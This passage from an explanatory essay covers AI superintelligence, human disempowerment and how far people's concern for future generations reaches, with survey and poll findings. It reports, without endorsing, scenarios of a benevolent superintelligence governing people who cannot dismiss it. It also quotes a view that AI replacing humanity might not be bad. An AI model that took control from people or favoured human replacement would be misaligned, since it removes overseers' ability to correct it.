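| Whatever gives them most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and the colonies collapse anyway |
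| Pass on information but never step in | They find it impossible to explain infection to an ant |
| Use their science, but only in ways an ant would recognise | They lead infected ants away and may not use an antifungal |
| Anything, as long as the anthill never changes | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood everything | A council guesses, and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

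If the ants limit their helpers to what ants can understand, the helpers can't do much for them, but if the helpers use everything they know, they end up deciding what is good for ants. So even if a superintelligence sincerely tried to obey, people might still have to choose between keeping control but achieving little with it and getting help that they don't direct. Conitzer allows that some of these arrangements may be tolerable and that "maybe we can settle for that", provided people admit what they are giving up.

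The human case need not be as bad as the comparison suggests, because people can talk, learn and complain. A patient who knows no chemistry can still report that an antibiotic worked, and voters could likewise judge many of a superintelligence's policies by their results. This would work poorly where the results take a century to appear, or where people disagree about what counts as a good result. Conitzer considers whether people might follow the superintelligence's reasoning with enough effort and help, but he sees no reason to be confident that they could.

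### Would well-governed people lose much?

Some people would welcome the arrangement. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of them all the time. A more dignified argument is that the parent already has little control over her life. Her vote has never decided an election, and her landlord, her two employers and the central bank, none of them especially wise or kind, settle most of how she lives. A good superintelligence could end her rent worries and find her daughter a superb reading teacher, so it is fair to ask what she would be giving up.

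In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) argues that if it is bad to live under a friendly superintelligence merely because nobody could stop it from interfering, then it is bad for the same reason to live under a perfectly good God. People who hope that God exists must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument. According to Charles Sturt University's summary of the work, *Super-AI*, Luck concludes that the loss of freedom would not be bad if the ruler tried to give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere for the right reasons. He doesn't claim that building such a machine would be a good idea.

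The comparison with God has merit, but God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make the machine good and then trust that they had succeeded.

Suppose two superintelligences offer to govern the parent's country and promise exactly the same services. People could vote every twenty years on whether to dismiss the first, but they could never dismiss the second. If she would give up anything at all to have the first, she values having a say, apart from the services. Much of that value is insurance, which she can want without having a theory of freedom. A ruler may turn out badly or fail to notice what people want, and a vote lets them correct the mistake.

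If both were guaranteed to govern perfectly forever, many people would care much less about the vote. There would still be the loss that Pettit and Sparrow describe, and reasonable people may disagree about how much it matters. But nobody who has to choose in advance could have that guarantee. The view that well-governed people lose little is most convincing when we assume the government will be good, and the insurance is for the possibility that it won't be.

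The parent is also less disempowered today than she seems. Her single vote counts for almost nothing, but millions of voters together do remove governments, and she can leave an employer or join a tenants' union. Children also live under rulers they didn't choose, but they grow up. Permanent disempowerment would take away both the collective power and the prospect of outgrowing dependence. A farmer under a brutal dictatorship has far less to lose. A kind superintelligence might be the best government he has ever had, and it would be odd to tell him to refuse it for the sake of a freedom he doesn't have, although his grandchildren might wish he had been able to ask for a time limit.

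Some of the projects on Scheffler's list would suffer even though people survived. A machine would find the cancer researcher's cure, and her patients would be just as healthy. But someone who has spent her life trying to get citizens to run their city more fairly would have nothing left to work for, however fairly the machine ran it. Johnston says he finds a human future without worthwhile lives at least as demoralising as no future at all, and one of his examples is a humanity that does nothing but take part in reality television. Comfortable disempowerment need not be like that, because people could still love each other, make music and bring up children. Most of the goods that Johnston thinks have value on their own would therefore survive.

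### If the future is rich and strange

People might escape both death and disempowerment and still end up with much less than they could have had. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if we do avoid one, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Multiplying them gives the expected value of the future. MacAskill illustrates this with figures close to his own views, an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as the best:

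0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible future

If survival became certain: 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of 2 points

If survivors were sure to reach the best future: 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points

On these figures, there is 36 times as much to gain from flourishing as from survival. But MacAskill concludes that the two deserve roughly similar priority, because flourishing may be much harder to influence.

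The result depends heavily on the 10%. MacAskill suggests that most people would describe utopia as a society like today's, but with plenty of everything and without the worst flaws. He thinks this might be far closer in value to the present world than to the best future. But suppose the parent thinks such a society would be 95% as good as the best future, and expects survivors to build it. With the same 80% chance of survival, making survival certain would gain 19 points and perfecting the future would gain only 4, so survival would matter nearly five times as much as flourishing.

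She might also object to MacAskill listing permanent disempowerment with extinction among the catastrophes that leave a future of roughly zero value. To her, a future in which her great-grandchildren are healthy, loved and powerless would be far better than one in which they are never born, even if it has almost none of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so he doesn't ask anyone to commit to a particular utopia. In the meantime, he wants "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. It would probably have little existential risk, room for many moral outlooks and careful ways of making big decisions. People who have never thought about the far future could want all of that for their own town.

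But if nobody knows what the best futures look like, people might not recognise one. The forum post *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* starts from this worry. Alien AIs might replace humanity, or humans might spend a million years growing into something the size of a galaxy. Videos from either future would look like nonsense to people today. Why then should anyone prefer the second?

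One answer in the post is that some human projects, such as friendship, teaching and the attempt to understand things, would continue in greatly changed forms. Another is that people care about developing in their own way, by their own standards. The post puts most weight on a third, that human standards are more likely than alien ones to lead to things that really are worthwhile. A viewer couldn't tell from a short video of that future whether human standards had done so, and would need to work through the decisions that produced that world, in order, along with the arguments for them.

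A more ordinary example makes the point about videos believable. A ploughman from 1400 who watched silent footage of the parent's friend at work would see her stare at a lit panel for eight hours and move her fingers. He would be wrong to call it meaningless, but he would have to learn a great deal before he could see why. The post's claim that human development would go well is less well supported. A future's strangeness isn't evidence that it is bad or that it has hidden depth, and the post acknowledges that a much wiser observer might still decide that such a world had gone badly wrong.

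Writers disagree about whether it matters if the inheritors are human. Callard doesn't mind if they have "robot bodies with 11 arms", as long as they take up the quest. Scheffler thinks nonhuman successors might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but he doubts that people would find them as good as human ones. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took humanity's place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it would in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would welcome strange and wonderful minds, and think humanity should build some one day. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to fill the galaxies with things that nobody is there to enjoy,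 because it may not be conscious and probably wouldn't care whether anyone else was.

That expectation is disputable, but the disagreement with Sutton is partly about what replacement would bring. Most people would agree that a universe with nobody in it is a poor successor to this one. Unfamiliar people are a harder case. The philosopher Stefan Riedener has argued that not knowing how they will differ from us can be a reason to care less about them. The parent may find it difficult to feel anything for a descendant whose life she can't picture, but she can still hope that the descendant will be loved and will find that their life makes sense.

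### Which stakes need large numbers?

One way to see what would be at stake is to consider a future with few people, in which humanity never leaves Earth, the population settles at 100 million after the present generations, and an unpreventable natural disaster kills everyone in 500 years. If people live to eighty, about 625 million would still be born, less than a tenth of the number alive today.

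If the future is short and confined to one planet, the four billion galaxies no longer count toward what is at stake. MacAskill's ratio would probably shrink too, because a good outcome and the best one would be closer in value.

If humanity had only 500 more years and a population of 100 million, the danger to people now alive would be the same. Most of what Scheffler describes would also remain. The cancer researcher's work would still be worth doing, and the people he imagines were reacting to being the last, not to how many others would have come after them. The republican complaint doesn't depend on numbers either, since it applies even to one slave with a kind master. And a language or a craft can pass from teacher to pupil for twenty generations in a population of that size.

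Some of these losses are still greater when they affect more people. Taking self-government from 625 million people is worse than taking it from a village, and a government with a fixed budget would have to consider that. But the parent could care about either loss without knowing how many people it affected.

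## How far does people's concern for the future reach?

The parent with two jobs is invented, so her feelings can be made to fit any argument. Psychologists have asked several thousand real people how far into the future their concern extends, and pollsters have asked people whether AI frightens them. Many say they care about people who will live centuries from now, although their answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

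### Counting generations

The Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy of North America has a traditional principle that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) investigated how many generations other Americans would count. They ran five studies with 3,876 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and defined a generation as everyone born within 25 years. Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as starting about a hundred years from now, which is around the fourth generation.

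In the first study, participants typed in how many future generations "we" should have in mind when making collective decisions. Most people's answers averaged about nine. In a second study, participants said how many generations governments should have in mind when making laws, and the average was about eight.

About a fifth of participants gave much larger numbers. Law and colleagues identified this group with a separate questionnaire about people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Its members expressed strong concern for people 1,000 years away (more than 75 on a 100-point scale) and at least as much for people at each later date. On average, they wanted collective decisions to take account of 19 generations and governments to consider 14.

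Two of the other studies measured concern itself. In one, participants divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and the next hundred. They gave more than half to the present and almost nothing to anyone beyond about the fiftieth generation. Because participants could give points to one generation only by taking them from another, the final study removed the limit. Participants placed the present generation and each of the next fifty in a diagram of a moral circle, and could put all of them at the centre. The centre scored 3, the fringes 1 and anywhere outside 0. Among the majority, the average score first fell below 1 at the eighth generation, where it was 0.92. Among people whose concern had not declined on the questionnaire, it was still 1.22 at the fiftieth.

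Law and colleagues are struck by how closely this matches the seventh-generation principle, but the match depends on the cutoff they chose. They describe concern beyond the seventh generation as near zero, yet 0.92 is almost a third of the maximum. When they counted any concern at all, it extended to about thirty generations.

The minority's answers are also hard to reconcile. They had expressed strong concern for everyone living 1,000 or more years from now, but then placed the fiftieth generation, 1,250 years away, near the edge of their moral circle, though still inside it. Their concern may appear this strong only on the questionnaire used to select them.

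### The broken bottle

Law and colleagues also tested whether they could extend people's concern further into the future. Using an example from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, they asked some participants in the final study to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child who would soon walk that way, then asked whether they would pick up the pieces. The participants then read that it makes no difference whether the child cuts herself in a week, a decade or a century. After reading that future lives have as much value as present ones, they spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do for people who will live later.

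People's concern extended about ten generations without the exercise and about forty with it. Participants who did the exercise also expressed more concern for the present generation, which counts against the idea that caring about future people must mean caring less about people alive now.

Despite the fourfold increase, the exercise raised people's concern by only about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who had done the exercise would show more concern than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A small rise can extend the horizon a long way if concern declines slowly from one generation to the next, because the average then takes many more generations to fall below any fixed level.

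Some participants may simply have given the answer the researchers seemed to want, after reading an argument for it and writing an essay in support. The researchers did not test whether the change lasted.

### What the averages hide

The question about collective decisions is leading because it opens with the statement that an obligation to protect the world for future generations is "a universal value that most people share". Participants who wanted to answer "none" had to reject a value they had just read was universal.

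A companion study, *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, suggests that this opening did not produce the long horizons by itself. Law, Young and Syropoulos asked about collective and government decisions without it, and the answers averaged 17 and 16 generations, compared with about 11 and 9 across everyone in the earlier samples. But participants could only answer from 0 to 50, and they may have taken the maximum as a hint about what a normal answer was.

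A bigger problem is that the answers varied widely. In the first study, the majority's average of nine generations had a standard deviation of 17. If nine people answered 3 and a tenth answered 60, the average would be 8.7 and the standard deviation 17, almost the same as in the study. But the typical person in that group would want to look only three generations ahead, which stops short of the far future. The real answers may have been distributed differently, but a few very high answers can produce an average that hardly anyone shares. The median, or middle answer, would better represent the typical person, but both papers discuss the averages and show the medians only in charts.

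The companion study recruited about 1,000 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and party. Half of them filled in the moral circle for themselves. The researchers recorded each person's cut-off, the generation at which concern fell to zero and stayed there. The average was 28, with a standard deviation of 21. The scale ran from 0 to 50, so the standard deviation could not have been much above 25 even if everybody had chosen one end or the other. At 21, it means that many people were near the ends. Some stopped caring within a few generations, while others still cared at the end of the scale. Very few people may have had a cut-off near 28, and the average might have been higher on a longer scale.

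The other half guessed how their fellow Americans would answer. They put the average cut-off at generation 21, seven generations too early, and guessed 13 generations for both collective and government decisions. The researchers conclude that Americans underestimate how much other people care, and that this may discourage them from supporting long-term policies. The parent, for instance, might not mention her great-grandchildren at a town meeting because she expects her neighbours to find it odd, and they might keep quiet for the same reason.

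Another possible explanation is that people exaggerate their own concern when a researcher asks about it, but judge their neighbours more realistically. When guessing other people's answers, they may also have pictured a typical American rather than the average. If a few very large answers raised the average, a correct guess about the typical answer would still look too low.

### When caring costs something

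Law and colleagues acknowledge that people may express more concern in a survey than they would show if they had to give something up. In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law et al. (2024) used a harder test, asking Americans to choose between saving one person alive today for certain and possibly saving ten people in the future. The future people lived between 100 and 100,000 years from now, and the chance of saving them ranged from 0% to 100%.

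Someone who counted every life equally and cared only about the expected number saved would choose the ten future people over the one present person once the chance of saving the ten rose above 10%, since a 10% chance of saving ten people saves one on average. A participant who switched only at 75% would be treating an average of 7.5 future lives as equal to one present life, and so valuing each future life at about 13% of a present one.

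The researchers found that people required a higher chance of success the further in the future the ten people lived. This could be partly because people prefer a sure thing, and saving the present person was always certain. But in a later version, where saving the present person was also uncertain, people still accepted more uncertainty for present lives than for future ones.

These choices were hypothetical too, and participants may not have believed that anyone could be certain of saving a life 100,000 years from now. Law and colleagues report that when real money is at stake, people still tend to prefer smaller benefits for the present generation to larger ones for later generations. They also report that people whose concern doesn't decline with time give more to charities that work for the future. So what people say about the future is somewhat connected to what they do, though they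 are less generous when they have to give money.

### Who gets the credit for helping

Law and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which most people judged an act that did the most good in the far future to be morally worse than one that helped fewer people closer to the present. These participants also considered someone who helped the far future less moral, less trustworthy, and a worse friend and leader, and they were less likely to choose that person as a partner in economic games. The minority whose concern doesn't decline with distance judged the opposite way.

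This may help to explain why people hesitate to say that they worry about the year 3000, but it does not show that most people disapprove of the worry. The altruists in these experiments had helped someone distant instead of someone nearer, and a friend who does that might one day pass over you. Participants could think it reasonable to care about distant people and still object to putting them first. If the parent funded a monthly donation for the people of 2126 with money she had saved for her daughter's reading lessons, her neighbours would probably object to where the money came from.

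Distance in time also affects whom people choose to help. In *Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism*, Schubert, Caviola, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to choose between a charity that helped their compatriots and one that helped whoever needed the money most, in any country. The further in the future the beneficiaries would live, the more participants preferred the global charity.

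One possible reason is that people doubt the United States will exist by then. The researchers therefore told some participants to assume it would still exist in 5 or 500 years. This weakened the effect but did not remove it. In another study, distance in time also reduced people's preference for their local community, and even for their family and its descendants.

The researchers suggest that all distant people seem so remote that the difference between a compatriot and a foreigner shrinks by comparison, and they wonder whether thinking about the long term could make people more cosmopolitan. It might, but a choice between two charities shows only relative preferences. Someone who cared about no one 500 years from now, American or foreign, would also show no favouritism. The finding is better evidence that concern for distant people, where it exists, is less tied to nation and family than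 most concern for the living. Such concern suits a future in which one system might govern everybody.

### Is the last fifth of humanity different?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. He himself believed the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might have a very long history.

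Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and reduced the smaller death toll to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked the absence of a catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater.

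If only deaths count, the first difference is four times as great as the second. With eight billion people alive, the first 80% is 6.4 billion deaths and the last 20% is 1.6 billion. To judge the second difference greater, a person must think that losing humanity's whole future is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths.

Parfit was right about most people. Only 23% of the British participants who gave the expected ranking thought the step to extinction was the greater one, and only 19% of the Americans did. Other versions of the question changed the result:

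| Version of the catastrophe | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| It kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| It leaves 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

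Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the future. That would explain why more people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when they were given a short reminder of what extinction would end. The researchers suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder about the question. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning did agree with him more often.

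But half the British participants and 61% of the Americans read the reminder and still thought the first difference was greater. They had just been reminded of the future, so they probably hadn't overlooked it, but they may have doubted that it would be good. When Schubert and colleagues asked a separate group of Americans, they expected, on average, a future only slightly better than the present. Someone who expects the future to be much like the present, including its wars, has less reason to think that losing it outweighs billions of deaths. The utopia version removed that doubt, and most people who read it thought the second difference was greater.

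Most participants did not treat total sterility as a disaster of its own kind, though the accounts of Scheffler and Callard, who describe a similar world, might lead one to expect it. Among Americans, the increase was small enough to be chance. But participants were asked which step is greater, so they could find the prospect of a last generation dreadful and still think that sterility for the first 80% did more harm.

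The researchers also recruited a small group of people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. In the plain version, which included no reminder and no utopia, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking thought extinction was uniquely bad. So when people who work on these risks call extinction uniquely bad, most of their audience doesn't share that judgement, at least at first. The audience does agree that extinction would be bad, although less overwhelmingly than one might guess. In the separate group of Americans, 78% called it bad, and on average the group felt strongly that it needs to be prevented.

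Every version of the question was about death or sterility. A superintelligence could take away people's power without killing or sterilizing anyone, so we can't infer from these answers how bad people would find that.

### Five per cent and thirty per cent

People can think preventing human extinction is important without making it their top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and wanted it to receive far more resources than it does, but they ranked it as one of several important problems. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, while participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority.

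A 5% chance of losing eight billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. Anyone who does that calculation may be baffled that 5% is not enough. People may not have done it, or may not have meant their 5% very seriously, since few people have much practice estimating the chance that everyone will die.

The threshold is also weak because it is based only on the overall level of risk, while the case for spending depends on how much an effort would reduce that risk, as in the cost-benefit calculation about AI programmes. Still, it is a natural rule for busy people who can't assess programmes one by one, and most people use a similar rule to decide whether a strange noise in the car needs attention.

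Coleman and colleagues found it hard to change these priorities by giving people reasons. This is compatible with the broken bottle results and with the large shifts that Schubert and colleagues produced by rewording a question, because those researchers changed how much concern people expressed or how bad they judged extinction to be. Deciding that preventing extinction should come before hospitals and schools is a bigger step. A person may sincerely agree that the people of generation forty matter and still rank problems as she did before.

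### What Americans said about AI in 2026

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly.

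That result does not depend much on the wording. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gave an almost identical figure of 63%, although Pew counted "not sure" as an answer and 16% of people chose it. Fewer people in Pew's survey said that the pace was about right or too slow, so most of those who were unsure seem to be people who would otherwise have given one of those answers. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. Many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one, as 37% did in a Pew survey, but in every survey more people were negative than positive.

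A person may want AI to slow down because of her job or her electricity bill without fearing for humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about that fear in September and found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The usual headline figure of 73% combines the two groups. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Much of the fear is therefore about what people will do with AI, and fear of an AI that governs in its own right comes second.

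The AP-NORC poll came closest to asking about government by AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Democrats and Republicans agreed about this. Agreeing was easy because the question included no tradeoff, but the result does show that concern about human control isn't limited to science fiction fans. Quinnipiac did include a tradeoff, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

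Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a late-spring poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

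| What people said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI is one of my two top issues | 6% | Jain |
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
| I am very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| I am very or somewhat concerned about that | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Keeping AI under human control is extremely or very important for the government | About 80% | Ortutay and Sanders |

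The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is too strong a description of voters. A voter facing a rent increase may name housing and health care when limited to two issues, even if she also cares about AI. Jain argues, plausibly, that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Voting on an issue is also hard when no candidate seems able to deal with it, and 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Some voters may also have called extinction likely without quite believing it, especially if they still plan their pensions as usual.

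### "Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse"

In March 2026, six months before the Quinnipiac poll, an article appeared with the opposite headline, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026). It described a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The researchers concluded that extreme negative attitudes were not the norm and that the public was generally positive about AI.

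The date of the study explains part of the difference. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Prolific users in June 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year about AI causing the end of humanity. Those are minorities, so the study fits the polls from that time. The latest figures are 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Since conservative opinion has barely changed, the date cannot explain the whole difference.

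The wording probably accounts for much of the rest. Guingrich and Graziano asked about a worry that AI *will* take over the world, while Quinnipiac asked about concern that it *could potentially* threaten human survival. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe could truthfully disagree with the first statement, because she doesn't expect a takeover, and also truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned.

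The answer options also affect the results. A person who is only a little uneasy may well disagree with an "I worry" statement, but on Quinnipiac's scale she can choose "somewhat concerned", and the headline figure groups her with people who are very concerned. If we count only the very concerned, the share of Americans who fear for human survival falls from 73% to 38%, a minority. Guingrich and Graziano had also asked some of their participants to chat with a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey, which in 2023 may have made world domination seem a fairly distant prospect.

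We still can't tell how much of this is moral concern. Somebody who fears that AI could threaten human survival may be thinking of her own survival, her daughter's, or that of people in 2126. The psychologists who asked about distant generations mostly left AI out, and the pollsters who asked about AI didn't mention those generations. Researchers could learn more by describing a superintelligence that treats everyone now alive very well but leaves the eighth generation with no say in how they live, and asking people what they would give up to prevent that outcome.

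## Why does concern weaken with distance and numbers, and is that a bias?

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith asked how a humane man in Europe would react to news that an earthquake had swallowed all of China. Smith thought the man would express sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps speculate about the effect on European trade, and then return to his business or pleasures as if nothing had happened. The man would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people, provided he had never seen them.

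Smith, writing in the eighteenth century, then asked whether the man would sacrifice those hundred million lives to save his finger. Smith thought the idea would horrify him, and that the world had never produced a villain capable of entertaining it. So the feelings that keep the man awake don't settle what he is willing to do. Smith credited conscience for this, because he thought benevolence was too weak next to self-love to explain it. He pictured conscience as an impartial spectator. To compare his own interests with a stranger's, the man has to look at both from the position of a third person who has no particular connection with either.

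The woods and distant mountains Smith could see from his desk seemed no larger than his little window. People learn so early to allow for distance that they hardly notice doing it, and he thought they correct their moral perspective in much the same way. If he was right, the parent's lack of feeling for the people of 2126 is as ordinary as a distant mountain looking small, and it does no harm unless she judges their importance by it. But the comparison is imperfect, because surveyors can measure a mountain, while people disagree about how much a stranger in 2126 ought to matter to her.

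### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known evidence that concern doesn't grow in proportion to numbers comes from a study prompted by the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to value the damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation. It paid economists to investigate whether the method works. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia what they would pay for wire nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000.

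The three groups offered $80, $78 and $88 on average, and the median was $25 in all of them. Individual answers varied so much that the true gap between the first and last groups could be wider than $8, but a rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that it is unlikely to exceed about $37. Even with a gap that large, people would be offering only about 50% more money for a hundred times as many birds. Desvousges later recalled being surprised that the survey failed this test.

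Few households can spend $8,000 on birds, so nobody should have expected a hundredfold increase. But a tight budget can't explain a rise of only $8 from a starting rate of four cents a bird.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defended the method. He conceded that a survey can produce this result but argued that good design usually avoids it. People may doubt that anyone will deliver what the survey promises, or they may answer a different question from the one asked. For example, if a habitat shelters five endangered species and a survey offers to protect two of them, a sensible person may reason that saving the habitat will save all five, and so be willing to pay the same amount for two as for five. Carson counted more than thirty tests that compared separate groups of people and thought the record made general insensitivity unlikely.

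Carson also re-examined an earlier, much-quoted finding by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. He read the amounts off Kahneman's own graph and found a difference of about 50%, which is more than slight but still modest for a whole province.

The bird survey was also a hard test, because each shopper saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, who worked on it, pointed out in a foreword to the 2010 edition that people in shops can compare the alternatives before they choose. A shopper who sees only the figure of 2,000 birds may have no idea whether that is a lot.

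Much of the disagreement is about what counts as passing a test of sensitivity. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, a paper on the value of health improvements, distinguishes weak sensitivity, which means paying more for a larger benefit, from strong sensitivity, which means paying roughly in proportion to the benefit, at least for small changes. The tests Carson counted look for weak sensitivity, and he noted that they don't show how big the difference in payment should be. Economists still disagree about stricter tests, such as whether the amounts people offer for the parts of a programme add up to what they offer for the whole. Whitehead (2024) defends the method on this point against Desvousges and two co-authors. Jerry Hausman, a critic for decades, called the method "hopeless" in 2012, according to the OECD.

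### One life, five lives, ten thousand lives

A newer experiment let people see the whole range of numbers. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to give to each of twelve projects that would save people from floods. For four of the projects in the UK, the average grants work out as follows:

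| People saved | Grant per person | Grant to the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | About £14,900 |
| 32 | £721 | About £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | About £76,100 |

Participants gave larger grants to projects that protected more lives, but the increase was far from proportional. The £100,000 limit made proportional grants impossible for the largest project. Few participants reached that limit for the two smallest projects, yet the grant rose by only 13% between them while the number of lives rose fivefold. Participants playing the minister may have assumed that a flood wall costs much the same whether it protects one person or five. The instructions also warned against spending more than necessary, so a small grant to a large project isn't always a sign of indifference.

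The same people then lay in a brain scanner and read headlines about real people in danger, mixed with warnings that they might lose credits towards a cash lottery. Activity in some brain areas rose with the number of credits at risk, but it fell as the number of British lives at risk grew, and it was highest for middling numbers of foreign lives. The response to credits makes it harder to argue that large numbers meant nothing to the participants, though brain activity is not a measure of moral concern and 25 people is a small sample.

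Strong emotion may partly explain why concern doesn't keep pace with the number of victims. *Frozen by stress* describes an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotionally rich way were willing to give about as much to save one as to save four. If one appealing panda already stirs nearly as much feeling as four would, then making victims more vivid can increase people's concern while making them less responsive to the number of victims.

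### Mary's ankle

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno varied distance in time while keeping the number of victims at one. In their first experiment, a woman called Mary trips while jogging and breaks her ankle. Half the participants read that this happened in the present year, 2022, and half that it would happen in 2047. Those who read about 2047 felt less distressed, but they expected Mary to be in about as much pain as the other group did. A second experiment, in which Mary wheezes and struggles for breath, had the same result. "People do buy the argument that pain is pain whenever it occurs," Coleman told Nautilus, in *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don’t Exist Yet*, but they care less about it when it is in the future.

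The decline was small. In the ankle experiment, if you picked at random one person who read about the present and one who read about 2047, the first would be more distressed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the date made no difference.

In a third experiment, nearly 2,500 people chose how much of $20 to keep and how much to give to a charity that works against air pollution. The researchers honoured the choices of five of them, picked at random. The charity's description mentioned either people suffering from respiratory illness today or people who will suffer from it in 200 years. Donations averaged $10.50 when it mentioned people today and $9.89 when it mentioned people in the future, a drop of about 6%.

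For their fourth experiment, Coleman and DeSteno recruited more than 1,100 participants and placed the breathless Mary 200 years in the future. People who only read about this future Mary felt less empathy than people who read about a Mary alive today. Another group had to spend thirty seconds imagining the future Mary in as much detail as possible, including the expression on her face and the sounds she made. They felt about as much empathy as people who read about the present-day Mary.

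No group spent thirty seconds imagining the present-day Mary. If one had, its empathy might have risen too, and the difference between present and future might have returned. The experiment shows that a lack of vividness can be overcome, but we can't tell whether that lack explains the whole difference.

Mary also has a name, along with other advantages that real future people lack. Andina and Sacco (2023), in *Emotions for Future People*, argue that future people are hard to feel for because nobody can say which individuals they will be and because they will be unlike us. The parent can't look at her great-granddaughter's face for thirty seconds, and if she imagines one, it will probably resemble her daughter's. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) add that people think about distance in time much as they think about social distance, so they may neglect later generations for some of the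 same reasons they neglect strangers.

### Why an AI catastrophe is hard to take in

Coleman and DeSteno suspect that harms from technology that doesn't exist yet may be especially hard to imagine, because people have little experience to draw on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a theory of why warnings about human extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and they identify three psychological barriers.

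People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. The message "everyone will die" may therefore hold the parent's attention only briefly.

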